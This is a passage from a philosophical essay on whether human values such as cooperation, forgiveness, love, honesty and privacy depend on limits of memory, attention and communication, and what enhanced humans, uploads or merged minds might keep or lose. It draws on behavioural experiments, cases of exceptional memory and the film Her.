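The objection is much stronger outside the laboratory. A man considering cheating his business partner cannot easily tell whether she will find out. Experiments that vary how long people have to decide don't give them the ability to work that out, so the results cannot show how people would act if they had it.

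### What experience does to the habit

Defenders of the hypothesis explain the failed replications by arguing that generosity is a habit carried over from daily life. Only people with cooperative lives would have the habit, and they would lose it in games they had played often enough to learn that selfishness earns them more.

Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, tested the effect of time pressure on giving with 963 Americans online. In one version of the game, the experimenter doubled the pot, so giving lost money. In the other, the pot grew sixfold, so each cent a player gave returned 1.5 cents to her. Time pressure made no difference when giving made money. When giving lost money, it made no difference overall but raised contributions by about 12 cents out of 40 among people who were new to such games and trusted others more than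 most. That is a big effect, but only 15% of participants were new to the games, so it rests on a few dozen people. A replication, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019), found no effect of time pressure, even when experienced players were left out.

Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, tried to make the game feel new by describing it to some of their 751 participants as a contest against opponents. Even with everyone included in the analysis, hurried people gave more under the contest description but not under the ordinary one. Cone and Rand infer that people have a general habit of cooperating, which familiarity with the game had suppressed. Many of their participants probably knew the ordinary version. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, which reports several failed attempts to find the effect,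 cites a survey in which the typical worker on the website they were recruited from had taken part in ten public goods games.

If this explanation is right, an ordinary person can lose a generous habit without any increase in brainpower, just by spending enough time where generosity doesn't benefit her. The risk to an enhanced person's or an upload's generosity would then come mainly from the people she dealt with after the change. If she kept dealing with the same friends and colleagues, she would have no reason to unlearn the habit, even if she thought much faster than before.

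### Punishing cheats, and the rule against killing

Other experiments limit people's capacity to think rather than their time to think. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) analysed data from 206 people who each played one round against each of 20 partners, half of whom cooperated. About half the participants also had to identify piano tones continuously as they played. After each round, players could spend up to 9 cents to take away ten times what they spent from their partner.

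The distracted players cooperated slightly less often. This does not contradict the hypothesis, because their partners were computer programs that always punished anyone who cheated a cooperator. If all levels of punishment were equally likely, a player who always defected lost about 15 cents a round, while one who always cooperated broke even. Undistracted players cooperated more in the second half of the experiment than in the first, but distracted players did not. Thinking may simply have helped people notice that cheating tended to lose money. By contrast, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 112 students, Costa and colleagues found that time pressure appeared to favour cooperation during the first 50 rounds.

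Mieth and colleagues' findings on punishment are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Undistracted players punished cheats more often than distracted players did, and they were less inclined to punish partners regardless of what had happened. Punishing a cheat cost the player money and brought nothing back, since she never met that partner again, so undistracted players should have punished less if thinking made people look after their own interests. The difference was again small, but it suggests that holding others to a standard of fairness can depend on having spare attention, in which case greater capacity might strengthen it.

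Experiments on moral judgement bear more directly on Hare's claim that people rely on simple principles because they cannot work everything out. In a sacrificial dilemma, participants judge whether it is right to harm or kill one person in order to save several. According to a popular theory, people reject the killing by intuition and approve it by deliberation, so a distracted or hurried person should stick more closely to the rule. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments that tested this. He found no significant effect in the up-close dilemmas that many researchers regard as the best test, or in a set of studies with 2,577 participants that measured attachment to rules separately from concern for consequences.

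The evidence on harm is mixed. Capraro turned the 2019 review into a meta-analysis, published as the journal article *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), which covers honesty, altruism and moral rules as well as cooperation. Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People acting on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike having less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when causing harm might put themselves at risk. Deliberation is therefore more likely to weaken the reluctance to harm than to weaken generosity, although Rehren's results give reason to doubt that it weakens even the reluctance to harm.

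### Better thinkers

Enhancement would raise a person's ability as well as give her a few more seconds, so differences in ability between people should also be informative. One common measure is the cognitive reflection test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In Capraro's example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who score well are good at checking a first impression. If the social heuristics hypothesis is right, they should also be the ones who check a generous impulse and drop it when they have time.

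In a 2016 experiment that Capraro describes, by contrast, Johannes Lohse found that time pressure had no effect on cooperation overall but reduced it among the people best at reflecting, who gave more when they had time to reflect. This is a single result in one subgroup, and such results often fail to replicate.

Differences in understanding also complicate comparisons between better and worse thinkers. In Rand and Kraft-Todd's study, 20% of those playing the version in which giving lost money could not say which choice would earn them the most. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that people who wrongly believe giving earns them more may give generously for selfish reasons. High scorers who gave less than low scorers in such a game might care just as much about other people but have understood the rules better.

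Even a clean comparison of people with different abilities might not tell us how enhancement affects values. Someone who scores well at thirty has usually been quick since childhood, and she learned to keep promises with that ability. The woman who promised to help her friend move would be enhanced as an adult, with her friendships and habits already in place. That might make her values more secure than those of a person born with the same ability, or it might leave her with habits that no longer suit her. Comparing people born with different abilities cannot show which.

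## Finite memory, attention and knowledge

Experimenters can give people more time to think, but not perfect memory or unlimited attention. One can still ask which human values would make sense for a being that had them. Aristotle asked a similar question about the gods in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He assumes that they are perfectly happy and considers which virtues they might exercise. They have no use for justice, because it would be absurd for gods to sign contracts and return deposits, or for courage, because nothing endangers them. They don't need generosity or temperance either, because they have nobody to give money to and no bad appetites to control. Aristotle concludes that the gods spend their time in contemplation, and that contemplation is therefore the best activity for humans too.

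This argument supports content dependence, but most of the limits it involves are not cognitive. Aristotle's gods have no use for justice and courage because they need nothing and can't be hurt. A woman with a perfect memory can still drown, or lose her savings if the bank doesn't return her deposit.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, draws a different lesson in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). It begins with Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and sails home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum thinks readers want him to refuse because the qualities they admire in him belong to a life with risks. Similarly, winning a race would be no achievement for a god who could be anywhere at will. But she does not tell people to accept every limit. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes her ideal as a transcendence that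 stays rooted in human life, and Lele's *Of transcendence* (2012) contrasts this ideal with rising above the physical world altogether.

It is hard to say which side of that line a better memory falls on. A runner who trains to get faster is still running, but someone who teleports to the finish is not. Remembering twice as much about one's friends' troubles seems more like training, but remembering every word they ever said might be more like teleporting.

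### The circumstances of justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice is useful only when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately generous. If nature supplied everything people wanted, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now divides up the air. Property would be equally pointless if everyone cared about other people as much as about themselves. When goods are extremely scarce, as after a shipwreck, survivors grab whatever will keep them alive, whoever owns it.

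Another of Hume's conditions for justice, rough equality of power, matters more for enhancement. He thought that if humans lived among creatures that could reason but were far too weak to make anyone fear their resentment, humans should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. By that reasoning, a radically enhanced minority would owe no justice to everyone else, because it would have nothing to fear from them. Critics, including Nussbaum, take this as a reason to reject Hume's account, arguing that people owe justice to the weak too.

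The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's idea and added cognitive limits to it. In the section of *A Theory of Justice* titled "The Circumstances of Justice", Rawls (1999) includes people's incomplete knowledge, their limited powers of reasoning, memory and attention, and the bias and anxiety that distort their judgement. These limits help to explain why people disagree about religion, philosophy and politics even when they argue in good faith.

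Better minds might therefore disagree less, but they would still need justice, because two sisters with perfect memories can both want their late mother's house. Rawls compares justice with physical courage, for which there would be no occasion if nothing threatened life and limb. A person may stay fair even when there is nothing left to divide, just as a firefighter may stay brave in a town without fires.

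Ignorance of the future supports fairness in a different way. Suppose ten people in a hundred will need an operation that costs $50,000, and nobody knows which ten. If everyone pays $5,000 into a fund, it covers all the operations, and joining makes sense even for selfish people. If everyone could foresee their own health, the 90 healthy people would each save $5,000 by leaving, and the other ten would have to pay the full price. The only healthy people who would stay are those who cared about fairness or about the ten.

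Greater foresight would remove a selfish motive for sharing risks, which is a serious practical loss, but people who had it would still understand fairness. Rawls tests principles by asking what people would agree to from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. People who know their place can still ask that question, as Rawls's readers do.

### Forgiving and forgetting

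The saying "forgive and forget" suggests that a mind that never forgot could never fully forgive. Basu (2022) defends part of this idea in *The Importance of Forgetting*, arguing that someone who has changed can reasonably ask others to stop seeing her in terms of what she once did. A friend who forgives her but keeps bringing the matter up treats her unjustly.

Basu distinguishes three kinds of forgetting. *No-trace forgetting* destroys the memory. In *archival forgetting*, the memory survives but becomes hard to retrieve, like an email 137 pages down in an inbox. In *siloing*, a person keeps the memory from influencing her other thoughts. Basu holds that forgiveness requires archiving or siloing the memory of the misdeed.

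A better memory would threaten archival forgetting most, because that kind of forgetting depends on slow retrieval. Basu gives the example of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose home went up for auction over debts that he later settled. Two old newspaper notices about the auction would have done him little harm in a library, but Google showed them to anyone who searched for his name. Someone who could recall every insult as quickly as a search engine could do similar harm to her friends.

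Siloing requires self-control, and a modified upload might be better at it than any human. In a footnote, Basu considers whether a being that could remember things without letting them affect it would have any duty to forget. It might not, but Basu adds that such a being would already be treating the memory as forgotten.

In *Forgiving Unbound*, Caravà and McCarroll argue that forgetting a wrong without a trace would make it impossible to forgive. They describe Amanda, who divorced her husband after he cheated on her for years and who still feels bitter whenever she thinks of him. If she lost every memory of the affair, her bitterness would end, but she wouldn't have forgiven him, because she would no longer know that he did anything wrong. An upload that deleted its painful memories would be in the same position. They think it helps to forget selectively, losing the emotional details but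 keeping the gist. They point to evidence that people with anxiety disorders forget the emotional details of bad events less than healthy people do, and suffer longer.

Forgiving may not require even that much forgetting of the event itself. *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies, with 1,479 participants, that compared people's memories of wrongs they had forgiven with memories of wrongs they had not. The forgiven wrongs felt less painful, but people remembered them just as vividly. People may simply find it easier to forgive wrongs that already hurt less. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forgiving a Wrong May Actually Make It Easier to Forget*, participants read about imagined wrongs and said which they would forgive. When later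 told to put some of these out of mind, they forgot more about the ones they had forgiven. That suggests forgiving can help people forget, as well as the other way round.

### People with exceptional memories

A few dozen people come close to having this kind of memory. Jill Price, the first person diagnosed with highly superior autobiographical memory, can say what she was doing on any date since 1980. But *Total Recall* (Rodriguez McRobbie, 2019) reports that when Price closed her eyes, she couldn't say what two researchers were wearing, though they had spent hours with her that day.

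LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked 27 people with this condition and 20 people without it to describe each day of particular weeks. The two groups recalled about the same amount from the previous week. People with the condition recalled far more from a month, a year and ten years earlier, though they too had lost many details within a month. By then, the others relied more on gist, while those with the condition still recalled incidental details. If Caravà and McCarroll are right that gist memories make forgiveness easier, people with the condition should find it harder to forgive.

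Some people who can't forget stay angry about old wrongs. Mamamia, an Australian website, reports that Price told a radio programme, "I'm still pissed about stuff from when I was five. And that's ridiculous." Basu quotes Nima Veiseh, who has the same condition, as saying that since he can't forget, "I have to genuinely learn to forgive". Both still value forgiveness, though Veiseh seems to think it takes other people less effort because their memories fade with time.

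These are only two people's accounts, and memory may not be the whole cause of Price's trouble. LePort and colleagues found that among people with exceptional memories, those with the most consistent recall also tended to be more obsessive. They suggest that such people may strengthen their memories by continually going over the past. Anyone who kept going over an injury would stay resentful. Bob Petrella, a comedy writer with the same condition, passes the time in traffic by recalling his best Saturdays in June. An enhancement that improved storage without encouraging brooding might leave people more like Petrella than like Price.

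Some evidence also suggests that people with exceptional memories can forget on purpose. Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, showed single words to 12 such people and 30 others, and told them after each word whether to remember or forget it. Five minutes later, both groups recognised fewer of the words they had been told to forget than of those they had been told to remember. The difference was 10 percentage points in the exceptional group and 12 in the other. The exceptional group showed more brain activity while trying to forget. Forgetting a word is much easier than letting go of a betrayal, so the result shows only that people can have a powerful memory and still have ordinary control over it.

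The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a more extreme case for decades. In *The Making of Mind*, he recounts that S. V. Sherashevsky performed feats of memory on stage, and charts of numbers from earlier shows kept coming back to him. He tried writing the numbers down and burning the paper, but that didn't help. One evening he realized that a chart had not appeared because he didn't want to see it, and after that he could keep the charts away. Every word he read also produced a vivid image, a problem he never solved. The images collided until he lost the meaning of the sentence, and abstract ideas tormented him. Someone who relived each quarrel with a friend that vividly might find it just as hard to judge the friendship as a whole.

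Forgetting may also be more a matter of attention than of storage. *Political Forgetting* (2026), on societies recovering from conflict, defines forgetting as a coordinated reduction in how prominent certain issues are in public life. Citizens can do this and still remember every fact. The philosopher Russell (2026) observes that people urge victims of terrible wrongs both to "forgive and forget" and to "forgive but never forget". A mind that could recall everything but chose what to dwell on could mostly follow both, although "never forget" can also mean dwelling on the past, which memorials are meant to make people do.

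### Love, loyalty and scarce attention

Loving someone takes a lot of attention, and people have a limited amount. In "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), the philosopher David Velleman argues that everyone has the kind of worth that makes a person lovable. We love only a few people partly because our capacity for love is limited. If that were the whole explanation, someone with a vastly larger capacity might love everybody, and would have no reason to favour her friends.

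Niko Kolodny offers another explanation in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003). If a woman has had the same friend for twenty years, the relationship and its history give her a reason to care specially about that friend. She doesn't have to think her friend is better than other people, or be too busy to get to know them. More attention wouldn't give her a shared past with a stranger. Ordinary experience also suggests that free time doesn't make people impartial, since grandparents tend to see more of their own grandchildren when they retire.

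Radical enhancement could do far more than retirement. A mind that could follow a million lives at once could build a history with each of those people. On Kolodny's view, it would have good reason to care specially about all of them. It would still be partial, since it would favour them over everyone else, but each of them might feel that something was missing.

Basu remarks that a teacher is hurt when a student forgets a meeting, because it implies that the teacher is unimportant to the student. A child is hurt much more when their parents forget to collect them from school. Forgetting implies this because people tend to remember what matters to them. If someone remembered the birthday of everybody she had ever met, her remembering yours would be no evidence of how much she liked you. She would have to show it in other ways, such as giving up a job to look after you when you were ill.

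Intimacy would survive more easily. Basu argues that it depends on sharing with some people what we keep from others. A mind with unlimited attention could still choose whom to confide in, provided that minds could still keep anything private.

Loyalty depends even less on scarce attention, because it matters most when interests conflict. If an employer wrongly accuses a woman's colleague of theft, she may have to choose between defending him and keeping her job. More attention wouldn't let her do both. The scarcity Hume described is enough to create this conflict. Aristotle doubted that a friendship could survive if one friend became a god, but his worry was about the distance between them.

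### Boredom

People value novelty partly because they are ignorant. Suppose a woman's usual restaurant deserves a score of 7, and a new one is equally likely to deserve 4 or 9. She has *N* dinners left in town, and each meal at a given restaurant is as good as the last. Trying the new place loses her half a point on average the first night, since its expected score is 6.5. But there is a one-in-two chance that it is better, and then she gains 2 points on each of the remaining *N* − 1 nights. Her expected gain from trying it is

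$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\,(N-1)-\tfrac{1}{2} = N-1.5$$

She should stay with her usual restaurant if she has one dinner left, and try the new one if she has two or more. With ten dinners left, trying it gains her 8.5 points on average. Once she has tried every restaurant in town, she has nothing more to learn and should eat at the best one every night. If she had known all the scores from the start, she would have had no reason to experiment.

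Most people would tire of eating at the best restaurant within a week or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* that natural selection turned the useful policy of exploring into an emotion, boredom, that people feel whether or not exploring is useful. He calls human boredom "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us". Most possible agents that maximise something, he argues, would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying one highly refined experience.

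Yudkowsky's account conflicts with Millidge's view that values lapse once the calculation behind them becomes easy. On his account, an enhanced woman who knew everything about the restaurants would still get bored, because her boredom doesn't depend on whether she has anything left to learn. She would lose it only if somebody altered the emotion itself. Yudkowsky adds that a mind that had lost the value would not want to restore it.

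Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, feared the opposite, that boredom would last too long. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken an elixir of life that stopped her aging at 42, and she is now 342. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thinks Elina's fate is more than bad luck. People have a reason to go on living if they have what he calls *categorical desires*, which don't depend on the assumption that they will be alive anyway. Wanting to finish a novel can be one, but wanting to be free of pain for as long as one lives is not. A never-ending life would be worth having only if the person living it was still oneself and the life still fit the desires that made one want it. Elina's character stays the same, so in time everything that could mean something to a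 woman like her has already happened. If her character changed enough to give her new interests, it would be unclear whether her original desires gave her any reason to look forward to that life.

A mortal mind could also run into this difficulty if it ran fast enough. At a thousand times the speed of a human brain, it would get through 342 years of thought in about four months.

John Martin Fischer, in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), replies that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but she can enjoy music, good food and sex indefinitely, as long as she spaces them out and varies them. Ordinary forgetting presumably helps, because a half-remembered symphony can seem fresh again. But if these pleasures depended on forgetting, we would expect people with exceptional memories to complain of boredom. Price complains of being overwhelmed,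 and Rodriguez McRobbie reports that all 11 people in an early study of the condition enjoyed replaying their memories. None of them has lived for 342 years, so this doesn't really test Williams's claim, but it suggests that a good memory alone doesn't make life dull.

Williams attributes Elina's boredom to her fixed character. A modified upload could try to avoid her fate by switching boredom off, but it might then become the mind Yudkowsky imagines, contentedly replaying the same experience. Williams foresaw this kind of remedy and rejected it, arguing that failing to be bored can be a sign that a person isn't noticing or thinking enough.

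### How each value depends on its limit

Poor memory makes forgiving easier, but it is neither the source of forgiveness nor part of its meaning. Amanda has to remember the affair to forgive it, and Price still thinks she should let things go even though she finds it hard. If the content of forgiveness depends on any cognitive limit, the limit is the offender's. People often hurt one another through carelessness or poor judgement, so better minds would have less to forgive. But they would still have betrayals to forgive, such as the husband's, which he kept up for years though he did not lack intelligence.

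Only some parts of partiality depend on scarce attention, and they do so in different ways. Scarcity helps explain why people love so few others, which is causal dependence. Remembering a birthday shows content dependence, because the gesture means something only when remembering is selective. Caring about someone because of a shared history depends on scarce attention in neither way, though a mind with a million close friends would have to find new ways to show each of them that they mattered.

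The taste for novelty is the clearest case of causal dependence, if Yudkowsky is right about its origin. The practical reason to explore is authority dependent, since it applies only to someone who doesn't yet know what she will find, but boredom can persist after that reason no longer applies. An engineer could also remove boredom from an upload that was still as ignorant and forgetful as any human, so either the limit or the value can be lost without the other.

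## Narrow communication between separate minds

Someone with a perfect memory and unlimited attention would still have no direct access to anyone else's thoughts. When a woman tells her friend that she will help him move, he hears her words and sees her face, but he has to guess what she is thinking. Griffiths lists this narrow communication as one of the three limits that shape human intelligence. Honesty, trust and respect for privacy all seem to presuppose that people can't read each other's minds.

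### How little passes between people

Information theory measures a message by how many alternatives it rules out. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human information throughput at about 10 bits a second in almost any task. A good typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The measure counts which key she strikes but not how hard, because only the choice of key affects the text.

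The rate is also low when finger speed doesn't matter. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its roughly 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements in that time means processing about 12 bits a second. Other tasks give rates between 5 and 50 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister think their estimates could be off by a factor of two. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

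In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues reported a higher rate for speech, an average of 39 bits a second. They recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages, and multiplied syllables per second by bits per syllable. Vietnamese syllables carry about 8 bits each and Basque ones about 5, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information.

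The figure of 39 bits a second is probably too high as a measure of what a listener learns. Coupé and colleagues calculated how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word, and ignored the rest of the sentence. After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", the word "tea" is easy to predict, but their method counts it in full. Zheng and Meister, who allow for more of this redundancy, get 13 bits a second for someone narrating in English. On the other hand, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the 39 bits leave out tone of voice and emotion, which can tell a listener more than the words do.

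The 10-bit figure has critics too. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he accepts the figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that inner planning runs faster. Zheng and Meister doubt that it does. They predict that a person with a brain implant would communicate at about 10 bits a second, a rate people can already reach by telephone.

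If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at about 10 bits a second, people can talk about as fast as they can deliberately think. Their thoughts stay private mainly because they control what they say, and a liar can talk as fast as an honest person. The slow rate matters more over a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would, by Zheng and Meister's estimate, learn less than 4 gigabytes. Telling a friend all of it at the same rate would take another hundred years.

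Xie and Alanwar distinguish the slowness of human thought from the separateness of human minds. If two uploads ran a thousand times faster than human brains, they could talk a thousand times faster, but each could still lie to the other. Honesty and trust depend on that separateness, so speed alone would change them little.

### If minds could read each other

Millidge expects AI systems to transfer mental states directly and to read one another's thoughts as they occur, which could make deception almost impossible. If enhanced people or uploads could do the same, they would have little use for honesty as a virtue. They would also have less need for trust. The American legal scholar Charles Fried argued in "Privacy" (1968) that trust requires the possibility of being wrong about someone.

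Privacy would suffer more directly. In "Why Privacy Is Important" (1975), the philosopher James Rachels argues that people maintain different kinds of relationship by controlling who knows what about them. A man can be frank with his wife about his fear of losing his job and still be businesslike with his employer. If his employer could read that fear in his mind, he would lose some control over what kind of relationship they had.

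Promises would still be useful if people could read each other's minds. Suppose a woman promises a friend on Monday that she will come to an event, and on Friday she gets a better invitation. The friend could see on Monday that she sincerely meant to come, but that doesn't settle what she will want on Friday. Because a promise is meant to hold even if the intention changes, it gives her a reason to turn the invitation down, and the friend still needs her to have that reason.

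Helping without first checking how much you would have to give up would even become more valuable if people could read minds. In Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game, refusing to check earns trust only if the other player can tell, and a mind-reading friend could always tell.

People who could read each other's minds would also need to tolerate passing thoughts, which they rarely have to do now. Jiang notes that a brain can prepare a word or an action that the person then holds back. A friend reading the woman's mind on Friday night might see her picture the party and compose an excuse before deciding to keep her word. Few friendships would last if friends treated such thoughts as betrayals.

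### If minds could join

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe how two minds might merge into one. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and in laboratory tests the halves can then respond as if neither knew what the other had seen. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse, connecting two people's brains artificially. A few connections might only improve communication, but enough of them might produce a single mind. The link could run through an "exocortex", a prosthetic extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. People might also share memories without merging permanently.

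Millidge suggests that minds might want to merge to avoid problems of control. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province has to worry that the general may want the throne for himself. A mind that could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact would have much less to worry about. Millidge thinks these problems have kept empires small, and that without them "super-minds" could form out of many minds, as animals formed out of single cells.

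Individual rights would be the hardest value to carry over to merged minds. A woman may reasonably endure a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later. Making her suffer an hour's pain to spare somebody else is morally different, and Rawls objected to utilitarianism because it treats the two cases alike, as if humanity were one person. For a fully merged mind, the two cases would be alike. Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, asks how such minds would affect individualistic ideas of what people owe one another.

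Fairness would matter most just before the merger. Suppose a couple are choosing between living in the city and living on the coast. She rates the city 10 and the coast 4, and he rates them 2 and 9. If they merged into one mind that gave her ratings a weight of *w* and his a weight of 1 − *w*, it would score the options as

$$\text{city} = 2 + 8w, \qquad \text{coast} = 9 - 5w$$

With equal weights, the coast wins by 6.5 to 6. The city wins if *w* is more than 7/13, or about 54%. Millidge compares such weights to shares in a company, and expects some minds to hold more than others. A couple with separate minds can renegotiate an unfair bargain later, but once they have merged, neither partner exists separately to object to the weights.

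The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue in "In Defence of the Hivemind Society" (2021) that people are too quick to find this prospect horrifying. Their two main arguments are that people should be open to values other than today's individualist ones, and that a hivemind society could be a desirable way to live. The first argument is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it would support openness to almost any change in values. For the second to succeed, Danaher and Petersen have to persuade someone who would stop existing as a separate person that she would benefit too.

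### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, may come closer to sharing a mind than any other two people. They are joined at the head, and scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. Their family and their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, believe that each girl receives some of what the other senses. Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

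The bridge between the twins' brains is well documented, but what passes through it is much less certain. Most of the public evidence comes from the family, journalists and documentary makers, who describe the twins seeing through each other's eyes and communicating silently. Few published experiments rule out ordinary cues, such as a small movement of the other twin's head. The reports also don't show whether the sisters share one experience or have two similar ones.

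If the reports are roughly right, two people can share tastes and sights without becoming one person. The ketchup story makes sense only if one sister enjoys a flavour that the other can't stand. They would still need fairness, since one of them has to give way at lunch, and they might need it more than other sisters because neither can get away from the other. But they have been connected since before birth and their link may be mostly sensory, so we can learn little from their case about adults who join their memories and plans.

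### Loving 641 people at once

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system. He eventually asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

Samantha's other conversations need not leave any one person with less. At 13 bits a second each, 8,316 conversations add up to about 108,000 bits a second, roughly twice the speed of an old dial-up modem. Theodore can follow only one conversation at a time, so he assumed without asking that Samantha was doing the same. Part of what hurts him is learning so late that she wasn't. A wider channel between them would have let him know sooner, but it would not have given him the exclusive love he thought he had.

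Before leaving Theodore, Samantha compares their relationship to a book whose words have drifted far apart. To a mind a thousand times faster than his, a two-second pause would seem to last over half an hour. The philosopher Troy Jollimore's 2015 essay on the limits of love in *Her* takes its title, "This Endless Space between the Words", from that speech. In *Love's Vision* (2011), Jollimore describes love as largely a way of seeing, in which the lover pays someone close and generous attention and is partly blind to the attractions of other people. Samantha seems able to pay that attention to all 641 of the other people she loves, but apparently without the blindness. Theodore can no longer understand much about Samantha. Love between minds so unequal would lack mutual understanding even if the faster one was entirely sincere.

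### Would minds stay separate?

People who could open their minds might choose not to. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes a person's own statement only when she selects and authorises it, so an interface could be built to wait for her permission. That would protect her from eavesdropping, but perhaps not from social pressure. Suppose ten people apply to look after a child, and their reliability scores are 1 through 10. If they all keep their minds closed, the parents can only assume that each has the average score, 5.5, so applicants 6 to 10 gain by opening theirs. The average of the remaining five is then 3, so applicants 4 and 5 open their minds too, followed by 3 and then 2. Eventually only applicant 1's mind is closed, and the parents can infer that this applicant is the least reliable.

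People who valued their privacy more than the job would slow this process, and a law against asking could stop it, but economic competition would encourage it. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 post to a futurist mailing list, argues that societies process information much as brains do, so uploads that shared information fastest would have an advantage over those that kept to themselves.

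Another reply is that people already merge to some extent. A commenter on Millidge's talk points out that people care about the interests of friends and family as well as their own, and set up firms and institutions that combine many people's aims. Suppose a woman values each of her husband's gains at a fraction *a* of her own. If *a* is zero, she is indifferent to him, and if both of them have an *a* of 1, they want the same outcomes. Even then, they have separate beliefs, each feels only their own pain, and either can leave. Someone who has merged completely may not be able to leave, so marriage is a poor guide to complete merging. Millidge also considers a looser arrangement modelled on slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse. If minds could do that, they would need to trust one another every time they joined.

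The speed of light also limits communication between minds. Millidge imagines a mind spread over a shell of computers around a star. The shell would be several light-minutes across, so the whole mind could have only about one thought every few minutes. A colony at Alpha Centauri, over four light-years away, would have to think for itself, and the parent mind would have to hope that the colony kept the parent's values. Even on Earth, light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel a distance equal to the planet's diameter. To minds running a thousand times faster than ours, that would feel like 40 seconds. Two such minds on opposite sides of the planet would have a more halting conversation than two humans on the telephone, and promises would be useful to them. But the delay would not stop minds in the same building from merging. It makes a single universal mind unlikely but does not protect any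 particular person from being absorbed into a large one.

### Values whose purpose has been met

Some of the values that depend on separate minds are like door locks, which a town with no thieves can stop using without giving up the value of security. People check references, guard their reputations and ask for receipts because they can't see whether others mean to cheat them. If they could see, they would already have the protection these precautions are meant to provide. Millidge's remark that the disappearance of many human values might be a good thing is most convincing for values like these.

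Honesty is only partly like this. Its main purpose is to let people rely on what others tell them, and open minds would achieve that completely. But people also admire someone who tells the truth when a lie would be easier, and nobody would have the chance to do that if minds were open. People also value being trusted, and there would be no chance for that either. A teenager whose parents track her phone may resent it even if she comes home when she would have anyway, because she wanted them to take her word for it.

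Friendship might gain more than it lost if minds were open to each other. Another comment on Millidge's talk distinguishes friends who care about each other for their own sake from allies who cooperate because it is useful and would turn on each other if it stopped being so. People now have to guess which kind they have. If they could see into each other's minds, they would know, and people with real friends would stop doubting them without losing anything else.

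Privacy is different, because mind-reading would defeat its purpose. People want to be able to try out a bad idea or be afraid without an audience, and they would want this just as much if everyone could read their minds. Rights would lapse in a merged mind because it would have no separate members left to protect, which is worse than lapsing because people no longer needed them. Whether a merger is as bad as the death of its members depends on whether they survive in some form, and anyone deciding whether to join would need to know that first.

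## How far values depend on the human brain in particular

Step 1 of the argument can rest on the claim that people have their values because their minds are limited, or on the claim that they have them because of the particular brain and body they were born with. Someone with psychopathy calculates, remembers and talks under much the same limits as everyone else, but feels little guilt or sympathy. Jill Price's memory far exceeds the usual limit, yet her motives seem ordinary. So the usual limits aren't enough to produce ordinary motives, and at least one of those limits doesn't seem necessary for them.

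Whether a person's values come from her cognitive limits or from the brain's machinery for wanting and feeling affects what she should worry about before becoming an upload. If they come from her limits, running faster or remembering more could change them. If they come from that machinery, an upload that fails to copy it might not care about her friends, even if it is as slow and forgetful as she is.

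### Brain damage that spares intelligence

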